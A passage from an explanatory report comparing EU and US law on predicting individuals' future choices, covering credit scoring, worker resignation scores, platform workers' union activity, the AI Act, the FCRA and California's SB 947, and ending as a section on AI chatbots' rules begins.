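On the same day, the Court ruled on another SCHUFA practice, one closer to Matsumi and Solove's concern about old data. German courts release some insolvent people from their remaining debts, and a public register shows this for six months. SCHUFA copied the entries and kept them for three years. The Court held that a private agency may not keep them longer than the public register does, because the release is meant to let people take part in economic life again. The ruling limits how long an agency may keep the data behind a prediction rather than the prediction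 itself, but the effect on a borrower is similar.

### What a person can have explained

In Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, suggested that CK couldn't afford it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people who are subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to provide this information, and an Austrian court found that the company still hadn't explained enough. When CK tried to have that judgment enforced, a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much a company has to disclose.

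In February 2025 the Court answered that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over an algorithm or a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be sufficient. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

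Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access in each case. A national law can't rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is involved.

The Court tied this right to Article 22, reasoning that a person can't effectively contest a decision she doesn't understand. An explanation helps most when the data contain an error or the decision relied on a factor that shouldn't count. It helps less with the problem peculiar to predictions, because an applicant who learns that a short stay at one address lowered her score still can't show that she would have repaid. The duty to explain could also be hard to meet with the more accurate kinds of model. Heidemann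 and colleagues could only approximate the reasons for their best model's resignation scores, while the Court requires an account of the principles actually applied.

### Germany's rule on future behaviour

Germany does have a rule written specifically for predictions of conduct. Section 31 of its Federal Data Protection Act covers the use of a probability about "certain future action" by a person to decide whether to enter, carry out or end a contract with her. The statute calls this scoring, and a similar provision dates back to 2010. It allows scoring only under conditions:

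- the scorer must comply with the rest of data protection law;
- the data must demonstrably matter for the probability, according to a scientifically recognised statistical method;
- the score may not rest on address data alone;
- if the scorer uses address data at all, it must tell the person in advance.

Like the right to reasonable inferences, these conditions concern the quality of the data and the method. They set no minimum accuracy, so the German shop's credit bureau score, with an AUC of 0.683, could well satisfy them. Read literally, the section isn't limited to credit, so it would also cover an employer that used a resignation score to decide whether to extend a fixed-term contract.

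The validity of Section 31 is in doubt. The Wiesbaden court questioned whether the GDPR leaves Germany room for such a rule, and the Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court. If Section 31 is invalid, it can't authorise automated scoring, and SCHUFA would need to rely on the contract exception or on consent. In February 2024 the German government proposed a replacement, Section 37a. It would have treated future behaviour separately from ability and willingness to pay, and it would have barred scorers from using a person's name, address, social network data or bank account movements. Parliament hadn't passed the bill when the governing coalition collapsed, and it lapsed with the early election of February 2025, leaving Section 31 in place.

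### Two predictions that EU law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act lists forbidden practices, most of which have applied since 2 February 2025. One is using an AI system "to assess or predict the risk of a natural person committing a criminal offence" if the assessment is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their "personality traits and characteristics". The ban also covers selling such a system or putting it into service for this purpose. It doesn't cover systems that help a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts directly linked to criminal activity.

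The Act's preamble justifies the ban by the presumption of innocence, under which people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour". It lists nationality, number of children, debt and type of car among the traits that can't justify suspicion on their own. This is almost exactly Kerr and Earle's argument. It doesn't depend on accuracy, so a police force couldn't defend such a system by showing that its predictions usually came true.

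The word "solely" weakens the ban, as it weakens Article 22. A force that adds one relevant fact about a person's conduct to a profile can argue that it no longer relies solely on profiling. Its system would then count as *high-risk*, a category the Act permits under conditions. The ban does not cover predictions about places, such as which street will have burglaries.

The other ban on prediction is in the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Under Article 7, platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to "process personal data to predict the exercise of fundamental rights", including freedom of association, collective bargaining and action, and the right to information and consultation. A delivery company therefore may not use these systems to predict which couriers will join a union or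 go on strike.

The next item in the same article forbids platforms from processing data to *infer* existing characteristics, including trade union membership, political opinions and health. Legislators evidently thought that a ban on inferring who belongs to a union would not cover predictions about who will join. This is a rare case of EU law separating unsettled facts from settled ones. It also answers the rewording objection for union membership, because a platform that relabels its prediction as a claim about the present breaks the rule against inference.

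The directive's ban also applies at an earlier stage than Article 22. It covers the processing itself, so a platform that computed a union score for every courier would break it even if nobody ever looked at the scores. The likely reason is that a courier who fears the company can foresee her joining a union may avoid meetings or stop talking to organisers, even if the company never penalises anyone. Here EU law treats making the prediction as the wrong, as supporters of a separate category of harm want.

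EU law bans some predictions about people's choices, but only for a narrow group of decisions, and because a legal guarantee applies to each. Committing a crime and joining a union are both decisions, and EU legislators haven't imposed a comparable ban on predicting illness or accidents. They also haven't banned predictions of ordinary decisions, such as moving house.

### Late national laws on platform work

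EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. In August, Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech government had published a draft law, but expected its key provisions to take effect only on 1 January 2027, a month late. Germany was still drafting its law in May and had no plans to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reports that Hungary had taken no steps to implement the directive.

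The delay matters to couriers because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. National judges should interpret existing law in line with the directive once the deadline has passed, and the GDPR already restricts processing that reveals union membership. But if a Czech courier learned in mid-December 2026 that her platform had predicted whether she would strike, she couldn't simply cite Article 7 against the company.

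Debate over the new national laws may also have neglected the data rules. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany's plans, argues that discussion has increasingly narrowed to legal classification, such as who counts as an employee. It says the directive's requirements for transparency, and for humans to take or review decisions with major consequences, get less attention.

### Hiring and credit under the AI Act

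The AI Act allows most of the predictions that matter to students, employees and borrowers, but classes many of the systems that make them as high-risk. The high-risk list includes AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, AI used for decisions about promotion, dismissal or terms of work, and AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares a task for a human, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

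A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that humans can oversee it. The provider must also state in the instructions for users how accurate the system is and which metrics it used. A vendor that advertises a resignation tool as 95% accurate would therefore have to tell its customers what the figure measures, which would answer one complaint about these tools. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system at work.

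| Prediction | Specific rule | Effect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| That someone will commit a crime, solely from profiling | AI Act, Article 5 | Forbidden | 2 February 2025 |
| That a platform worker will join a union or strike | Platform Work Directive, Article 7 | Forbidden to platforms | National laws due 2 December 2026 |
| That a borrower will not repay | AI Act, high-risk list | Allowed with conditions | 2 December 2027 |
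| That an applicant will decline, if used to select people | AI Act, high-risk list | Allowed with conditions | 2 December 2027 |

A company that uses a forbidden system also risks a larger fine, up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3% for breaking the high-risk rules.

The two groups differ in whether the predictor has a recognised need for the prediction. Lenders need to estimate repayment, and EU law even requires them to assess whether consumers can afford a loan, whereas a platform has no comparable need to know which couriers will organise. The forbidden predictions are not necessarily less reliable or more damaging than the permitted ones. A refused mortgage, for example, can affect a family for decades. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, lenders may not use data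 from social networks to assess whether consumers can afford a loan, and an applicant whom they assess automatically can ask for an explanation and a human review.

### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending many of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package contains two laws, one on AI and one on data, which have progressed at very different speeds.

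The AI part is already law. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes the law's main effect as delay. The duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit scoring will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Legislators also added to the list of forbidden practices, but the new bans concern intimate images made without consent, such as those from "nudifier" apps. They kept the ban on crime prediction and added no bans on other kinds of prediction.

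The data part, which would amend the GDPR, is still a proposal. The Council of the EU announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament has not yet adopted its own, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Rudl expected Parliament's position in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). That date may slip because Parliament's largest group, the European People's Party, is divided and talks in Parliament have paused, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 notice from the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv.

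Four of the proposed changes could affect choice predictions.

The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions but would clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank could more easily justify refusing loans automatically, but applicants would keep their right to a human review. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a June draft in Parliament largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions that the civil liberties committee had proposed.

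The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that the governments kept the existing definition and would instead add an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that such data wouldn't count as personal for an outsider who can't identify the people behind it, but would count again once the outsider passed it to someone who can. Contractors who process data on a client's behalf would always stay under the GDPR. The early version of Rikunabi's service, which returned scores under the employer's own ID numbers, would therefore not benefit from the change.

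The governments would confirm that companies may develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest. In return, Cornelißen reports, people would have the right to object to any AI processing of their data, whatever its legal basis. Today people have no such right when their employer relies on a contract or a legal duty to process their data, so the change would benefit people whose decisions AI predicts.

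Under the Commission's proposal, an organisation could refuse access requests it considers abusive or charge for them, and EU governments also want to make refusal easier. This would work against employees, because an employee who suspects that he has a resignation score usually has to request his data to find out. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposal would weaken employees' data rights, and mentions Uber drivers who used access requests to defend their employment rights.

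In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the first compromise text for removing several of the most dangerous changes, but still asked legislators to reject the whole package.

### An employer that scores its staff

Suppose a private company in the EU with 1,000 employees wants to estimate who will resign within a year. This is not forbidden outright, but the company has to comply with several rules.

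A company that scores employees on how likely they are to resign first needs a legal basis. Consent will rarely work, because employees can't easily refuse their employer, and a resignation score isn't necessary to carry out an employment contract. The company will have to rely on its legitimate interest in keeping staff, which requires it to show that individual scores are necessary and that employees' interests don't outweigh its own. Necessity is hard to show if the aim is to plan recruitment, because a forecast for each department, without names, would be enough. The company has a better argument if the aim is to offer raises, though the phone company experiments suggest that a risk score is a poor guide to who would respond to an offer.

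EU law also restricts the data an employer can use to predict resignations. The model at Ashford and St Peter's used sick days, and a company in the EU that copied it would be processing health data. The GDPR forbids this without a special exception, and none of the exceptions fits a resignation forecast well. Using webcam images or typing patterns to detect unhappiness would break the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only biometric data, so it doesn't apply to software that looks for dissatisfaction in the wording of emails, although reading private messages would be hard to justify under the GDPR.

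The company must tell employees that it profiles them and for what purpose. It will almost certainly have to assess the risks in writing beforehand, because it would be systematically scoring people who depend on it. National law may add conditions. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on what the company does with the scores. If a manager talks to the flagged employees about their workload, it doesn't apply, because no automated decision affects them significantly. If the software removes all 250 flagged people from the promotion list, the company has made automated decisions that none of the exceptions allows, and in the example firm 180 of those people weren't going to leave. Many cases fall between these two. A human reviewer must have the authority to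 depart from the score and must use it, so a manager who follows the list in 245 of 250 cases is unlikely to count as a real safeguard. Withholding a training course may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, so the article may not cover the small disadvantages that can add up to a self-fulfilling prediction.

An employee can ask for the score predicting whether he will leave, and he can object to it. The company would then have to show compelling grounds for continuing to score him in particular, which is difficult when it could still plan with the scores of the other 999 employees. He can correct his length of service, but he can't have the score replaced just because he says he is staying. From 2 December 2027 the AI Act will probably treat the tool as high-risk if the company uses it for promotions, terms of work or evaluating behaviour. A company that uses the tool only to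 plan vacancies has a better case that it isn't high-risk.

EU law might forbid a delivery platform from predicting which of its couriers will quit. The directive on platform work bans predicting the exercise of "fundamental rights" and names three of them as examples. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the freedom to choose an occupation, so a lawyer for the couriers could argue that the ban covers predictions about quitting. The platform's lawyers could reply that the three examples are all collective rights, and that the broad reading would outlaw almost any prediction about a worker, since people exercise a right whenever they speak, marry or travel. No court has settled the point. If the couriers won, EU law would ban predicting resignations, but only for people who work through an app.

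## United States law on predicting choices

The United States has no general law on profiling. Federal law addresses predictions about people's choices mainly in lending, and regulators and job applicants have tried to extend the lending rules to employment. Some states are writing their own rules, and in 2026 California came close to banning employers from predicting what their workers will do.

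### Credit scores and the facts behind them

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970 in response to companies that compiled and sold files on people. The Act regulates *consumer reports*, which come from a consumer reporting agency and bear on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of living. To count as a consumer report, the information must also be used, or be expected to be used, in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or something similar. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others. A bank that scores a borrower from her payment history with that bank is therefore not making a consumer report, but it is using one when it buys her score from a credit bureau.

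Since 2003 the Fair Credit Reporting Act has defined a credit score as a value that lenders use to predict "the likelihood of certain credit behaviors, including default". Congress thus explicitly regulated a prediction about people's choices, though most of the mortgage defaults that Ganong and Noel studied were not really choices.

A lender that refuses a loan because of a consumer report must tell the applicant so and name the agency that supplied the report. If the lender used a credit score, it must also give her the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered hers. She can then get a free copy of her file and dispute any item in it. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or incomplete or that it cannot verify.

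The right to dispute covers the records in the file, not the score. Suppose a file wrongly shows that a borrower missed two payments, and her score is 610. Once the agency deletes the error, her recalculated score might be 660. If the file is correct, she can't dispute the 610, even if she will never miss another payment. The Act doesn't require agencies to include scores or other "predictors" when someone asks to see their file, although a separate provision lets consumers request a credit score.

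The Act keeps predictions lawful by limiting disputes to settled facts. If the duty to delete unverifiable information applied to scores, agencies would have to delete all of them, because nobody can verify in March whether a borrower will still be paying in December. Matsumi and Solove criticize this limit as a gap in the law.

Two other rules deal with problems specific to predictions. Agencies must drop most negative information after seven years, so an old default can't count against a borrower forever. They also generally can't sell consumer reports for targeted marketing, so a credit bureau can't tell advertisers who seems short of money this month. But the Act lets lenders buy lists of people who meet their criteria if they make each of them a firm offer of credit.

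### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, marital status and age. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a lender that turns down an application to give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender has to name the factors that counted, such as too many recent loan applications, and can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

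Such a reason helps an applicant find errors but doesn't let her argue that she would have repaid. The same is true of the explanations that the EU's Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

Regulation B also sets standards for scoring systems that use age. The lender must derive the system from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. Like Germany's Section 31, these standards set no minimum accuracy.

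The regulation also bars lenders, when they judge creditworthiness, from using assumptions or statistics about how likely any category of people is to have children, or to lose income as a result. Lenders had discounted the earnings of young wives because they assumed these women would soon stop working. Some of those predictions were probably accurate on average, since many women did leave work after having a child, but the ban makes no exception for accurate predictions. Like the EU's ban on predicting who will join a union, it protects people's freedom to make a decision without being penalized for it in advance. It covers only decisions about having children, so a lender may still predict whether a borrower will choose to default on her mortgage.

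### Worker scores as consumer reports

The FCRA has always applied to employment as well as credit. On 24 October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer finance, issued guidance on how the Act applies to scores that software companies sell to employers. The guidance, *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024), gives examples of scores the Act could cover, including predictions of union organising and of the "likelihood that a worker will leave their job".

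The CFPB argued that the Act covers reports used to evaluate someone for "employment, promotion, reassignment or retention", so it protects current staff as well as applicants. It also argued that a company can become a consumer reporting agency by collecting data about people to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. Its example was a developer whose phone app gives transport companies driving scores for their workers. If the developer uses data from other employers or public sources, it may be assembling or evaluating information about consumers.

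If that reading is right, an employer that buys resignation scores needs each worker's permission. Before acting against a worker because of a score, the employer must generally give her notice and a copy of the report. The vendor must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", investigate disputes, and supply reports only for purposes the Act permits.

These duties would not cover every use of a resignation score. In the Act, "retention" means the employer's decision to keep a worker, not the worker's decision to stay. A company that used the scores only to forecast how many nurses to train next year could argue that it wasn't evaluating anyone. The Act also doesn't require an employer that builds its own model from its own staff records to tell employees about their scores, because the employer isn't buying a report.

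The CFPB withdrew the guidance, along with 66 other documents, on 12 May 2025, less than seven months after issuing it. According to Forvis Mazars' *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, & Advisory Opinions* (2025), one stated reason was that the CFPB intended to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens. The National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), points out that the withdrawal notice did not question any of the documents' analysis or conclusions. The withdrawal was not necessarily final, because the CFPB said it would continue reviewing which documents to keep (SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025)).

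With the withdrawal, the agency stopped pressing this interpretation, so private lawsuits became the main way to test it. The Act itself didn't change, and the guidance had never bound employers or courts.

### The lawsuit against Eightfold

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed such a lawsuit against Eightfold AI in a California state court on 20 January 2026. Large employers such as Microsoft and PayPal use Eightfold's software to assess applicants. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collected data on more than a billion workers without their knowledge, scored applicants from zero to five, and screened out those with low scores before any human saw their applications.

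The complaint alleges that the scores are consumer reports, and that Eightfold never made the disclosures the FCRA requires or gave applicants a way to correct mistakes. It does not allege that the scores are biased. Fortune (2026) compares the argument to the rule that makes credit agencies explain a poor score. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, so a class of one million applicants could claim between $100 million and $1 billion.

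Eightfold had the case moved to a federal court and in April 2026 asked the judge to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it isn't a consumer reporting agency because it makes software that employers use internally to analyse information that applicants supply.

A 2019 decision, *Zabriskie*, may help Eightfold. The federal appeals court whose rulings bind California's federal courts held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency merely because it licensed software that lenders used to check loans. The CFPB had argued in its guidance that the decision didn't apply to worker scores, because Fannie Mae's purpose was to find out which loans it could buy, not to supply reports to others. The plaintiffs can make the same argument and add that Eightfold allegedly uses data that neither the applicant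 nor the employer provided. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 1 October 2026) still described the Eightfold case as a test of the theory.

National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) describes the scores in this case as estimates of an applicant's "likelihood of success". That depends on how well she would do the job, not on what she decides, so the scores are not choice predictions. But the plaintiffs' argument would apply equally to a score of how likely she is to decline an offer, provided the employer used it to choose whom to hire.

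A service like Rikunabi's would then need each student's permission in the United States, and an employer would have to show a student her report before rejecting her because of her star rating. She would learn far more than the Japanese students did. But she could dispute only the facts behind the rating, and an employer that used ratings just to decide whom to call would probably owe her nothing, because it wouldn't be deciding her eligibility for the job.

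### Inferences as personal information in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gives people rights over the personal information that larger businesses hold about them. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of traits such as someone's preferences, predispositions, behaviour or attitudes. Since 2023 the law has fully covered employees and job applicants as well as customers.

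In March 2022 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued a formal opinion that people can ask to see the inferences a business has generated about them, even if it drew those inferences from public records or bought data. His examples included "married", "homeowner" and "likely voter", so he treated what is partly a prediction of a decision the same way as a settled fact. A business need not reveal its algorithm, but it can't withhold the inferences merely by asserting that they are trade secrets.

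An employee who asks for his data should therefore receive his resignation score, if the law covers his employer and the employer keeps the score in a profile of him. He has this right even if nobody has used the score against him, which goes further than the FCRA. The other rights help him less. The right to delete covers only information the business collected from him, not a score it computed. His intention to stay doesn't by itself make the score inaccurate, so the right to correct inaccurate information is hard to use.

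California's privacy regulator has also written rules on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision, such as lending, hiring, promotion, pay, the allocation of work or dismissal. The business must tell people beforehand, explain on request how the system reached its result, and let them opt out, although it can often offer an appeal to a human in place of the opt-out.

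These rules don't apply to a business if a person who knows how to interpret the output considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules leave the same gap as Article 22 of the GDPR, since an employer can compute resignation scores for everyone as long as managers make the decisions.

The regulator also requires a written risk assessment before certain kinds of processing, including inferring an employee's performance, behavior or reliability from systematic observation at work, such as keystroke logging. This rule applies even if no decision follows, but it might not cover a model that uses only payroll data and length of service.

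### The ban that California dropped

California legislators tried to go much further and forbid employers to predict workers' behaviour. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced the first bill, SB 7, in 2025. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, said the bill would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, and would restrict the use of AI to predict their behaviour. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025.

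Newsom's reasons had little to do with prediction. He objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using harmless tools and restricted employers too broadly. His only example of an excessive restriction was a rule on customer ratings. HR Dive reports that he also expected the privacy regulator's coming rules to address some of the issues the bill covered.

McNerney introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, in 2026. Its definition of "predictive behavior analysis" covered less as the bill advanced. In March it included tools for estimating or changing almost anything about a worker, including personality, mood, conduct and plans, according to a California Legislature analysis. That definition would have covered personality tests and arguably training courses. According to another Legislature analysis in April, the bill banned predictive behavior analysis whatever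 the employer meant to do with it. An employer would have broken the law by computing resignation scores, even if it deleted them unread, just as a delivery platform in the EU breaks the law by predicting who will join a union.

By 4 June the definition covered only systems that predict or modify behaviour, beliefs or intentions, and the bill no longer banned them unless the employer intended to use the analysis for an employment-related decision (Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026)). Amendments on 16 June removed "modifies". The ban was still wide because employment-related decisions included those about pay, schedules, training and promotion. A manager could not have stopped training an employee, or offered him a raise, because of a score predicting that he would resign. The bill therefore treated the use of predictions as wrong even when the worker might gain.

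Supporters gave several reasons for the ban. A coalition of unions and privacy groups, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), wanted to protect workers from being disciplined for "actions they have not committed". This is Kerr and Earle's argument, and it would apply even to accurate predictions. The committee's analysis put more weight on inaccuracy, citing the study by Wang and colleagues as evidence that such systems often fall short of their promised benefits. McNerney argued that predictive analysis often discriminates against marginalised groups. Only the coalition's reason is an objection to predicting a person's conduct as a distinct wrong, because better data or fairer models could in principle resolve the other two concerns.

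Business groups replied that the bill covered even low-risk uses, would expose small employers to expensive lawsuits, and would discourage the development of tools that could reduce human bias. Uber and Lyft were among its opponents.

The general ban on prediction seems to have disappeared before the final votes at the end of August. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, doesn't mention it among the bill's safeguards, though the office had advertised it in May, when the bill first passed the Senate. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a summary of the final bill by the law firm CDF Labor Law, lists a much narrower rule against using automated systems to predict and take adverse action against workers for exercising their legal rights. In June the bill applied to an employer that predicts *or* takes adverse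 action, so predicting who would complain about unpaid overtime could have been enough to violate it. If the final act requires both, a prediction alone is lawful.

California Governor Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies mainly on one, a human must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the employee in writing. The penalty is $500 per violation, and employees can't sue on their own behalf.

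The bill's coverage also changed. The June version covered independent contractors and the "deactivation" of their accounts, which is how apps dismiss couriers and drivers. The official summary of the final version refers to employees and no longer mentions deactivation. The new law probably leaves out most people who work through platforms, because California generally treats app-based drivers as contractors. By contrast, the EU's ban on predicting union activity protects only platform workers.

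SB 947 was one of several workplace AI laws that Newsom signed. Another forbids employers to use AI to predict employees' emotional states, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which relies on a report in the *Guardian*. California therefore restricts some estimates of how employees feel now but still lets employers estimate whether they will leave. This is the rewording objection in reverse, because an employer that can't record that someone "is unhappy" may be able to record that he has a 40% chance of resigning by June, even if both rest on much the same evidence.

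### Prices and wages based on what someone will accept

A company that sets individual prices or wages is often predicting whether a particular person will choose to accept an offer. Suppose hospitals pay a staffing app $70 an hour for a nurse, and the app can offer a shift at $40 or $48 an hour. It predicts that one nurse, who has taken every shift this month, has a 90% chance of accepting $40 and a 95% chance of accepting $48. For a second, choosier nurse, it predicts chances of 20% and 80%.

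The app's expected profit is the probability that a nurse accepts times the app's margin. For the first nurse, that is 0.9 × $30 = $27 an hour at a wage of $40 and 0.95 × $22 = $20.90 at $48, so the app offers her $40. For the second nurse, it is $6 at $40 and $17.60 at $48, so the app offers $48. If the app couldn't tell the two apart, it would offer both of them $48, because its average profit would be $19.25 at that wage and $16.50 at $40. The prediction therefore lowers the first nurse's pay by $8 an hour, or $96 over a 12-hour shift.

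California's labour committee cited reports that nurses on gig apps such as ShiftKey get different pay for no apparent reason, though this doesn't establish that the apps were predicting what each nurse would accept. The 4 June version of SB 947 would have barred employers from using individual workers' data to set pay unless the differences in pay reflected the cost of performing the task, or the data related directly to the work. The first nurse's willingness to accept $40 meets neither condition. The privacy committee's analysis of the 16 June version does not list this rule.

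States have done more to regulate prices. Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses to tell customers, next to the price, when an algorithm has used their personal data to set it. A federal judge dismissed the National Retail Federation's challenge to the law in October 2025. The notice doesn't show what the algorithm predicted, so shoppers can't tell whether it raised or lowered their price, but they can compare prices elsewhere or browse without logging in. In 2026, Maryland banned large food retailers from using customers' personal data to charge them more.

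California's algorithmic pricing law, AB 325, amends the state's antitrust law, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), and targets competitors that use a common algorithm to coordinate their prices. A single shop that predicts how much each customer will pay doesn't violate it.

### Colorado and the push for a single federal rule

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI, aimed mainly at discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people when automated systems influence important decisions about them, and on letting them correct factual errors and ask for human review. Much as under the FCRA, people can challenge the facts behind a prediction more easily than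 the prediction itself.

The federal government has been trying to limit such laws, though in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for several years. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a group in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and asked for a bill that would override many of them. The order criticised Colorado's law by name, and the Justice Department joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit against that law shortly before Colorado replaced it. An executive order can't repeal a state's statute, so state laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

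In October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a new interpretation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which the Act overrides state laws on consumer reporting much more broadly than the agency had said in 2022. Courts don't have to follow this interpretation. If they did, and also accepted the theory in the Eightfold case that worker scores are consumer reports, the Act might override state rules on those scores.

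### A resignation score under federal and Californian law

Suppose the company with 1,000 employees is in California and large enough for the state's privacy law to cover it. Its model flags 250 people, 70 of whom will leave. Neither federal nor Californian law prohibits the company from computing the scores, and it doesn't need a legal basis such as a legitimate interest, as a company in the EU would.

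An employer's obligations depend on where the score came from and what the employer does next. The second column below applies if a vendor supplies the scores using other employers' data and courts accept the CFPB's withdrawn reading of the FCRA.

| What the company does | FCRA | California's automated decision rules (from 1 January 2027) | SB 947 (from 1 July 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans recruitment | Probably doesn't apply | Don't apply | Doesn't apply |
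| Stops training flagged staff | May require notice | Probably don't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Removes flagged staff from the promotion list | Requires notice and a copy of the report | Apply if no human is genuinely involved | Doesn't apply |
| Dismisses flagged staff | Requires notice and a copy of the report | Apply if no human is genuinely involved | Applies if the score is the sole or main basis |

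If the company builds the model itself, the FCRA does not apply. Employees could then find out about their scores mainly through California's right to see inferences, and in many other states they would have no such right.

Dismissal is the harshest response to a prediction that an employee will resign, and American law generally allows it. Employment in California, as in nearly every other state, is normally *at will*, so an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason that isn't specifically illegal. Discrimination law sets the most important limit. An American employer that copied the model at Ashford and St Peter's, which used age and sick days, could face claims that it had penalised older or disabled staff, though it could argue that it needed those data to predict well.

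From July 2027 a human will have to corroborate a dismissal based mainly on the score, but a prediction is hard to corroborate. Suitable evidence, such as supervisors' evaluations, work product and witness interviews, mostly concerns what an employee has already done. A witness might report that the employee is applying for other jobs, which would support the prediction without confirming it. In June the bill still required an "independent investigation", but according to CDF Labor Law's summary, the final version allows the reviewer to use the same data that produced the score. A manager could then confirm that the employee had six sick days and a long commute and count this as corroboration, even though 180 of the 250 people with such records were going to stay.

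SB 947 restricts predicting and punishing the exercise of legal rights. The employee's lawyer might also argue that resigning is such a right, because California law lets either side end an at-will job. The employer would answer that this reading turns a narrow rule into a ban on predicting resignations, and that the bill once included a general ban on predicting workers' behaviour, which legislators seem to have removed. That reply is strong, and it makes the argument weaker than the similar one that couriers could make under the EU's directive.

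## How AI models should handle requests to predict a particular person's decision

Laws such as California's SB 947 regulate employers that use predictions, but they don't stop a chatbot from supplying them. The companies that build chatbots have two kinds of rules. Usage policies are conditions that customers accept, and a company can suspend the account of anyone who breaks them. Other documents describe how the company wants the model to respond. A manager may break the usage policy and still get an answer if the model doesn't recognise that her request is forbidden.

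### What the developers' rules cover

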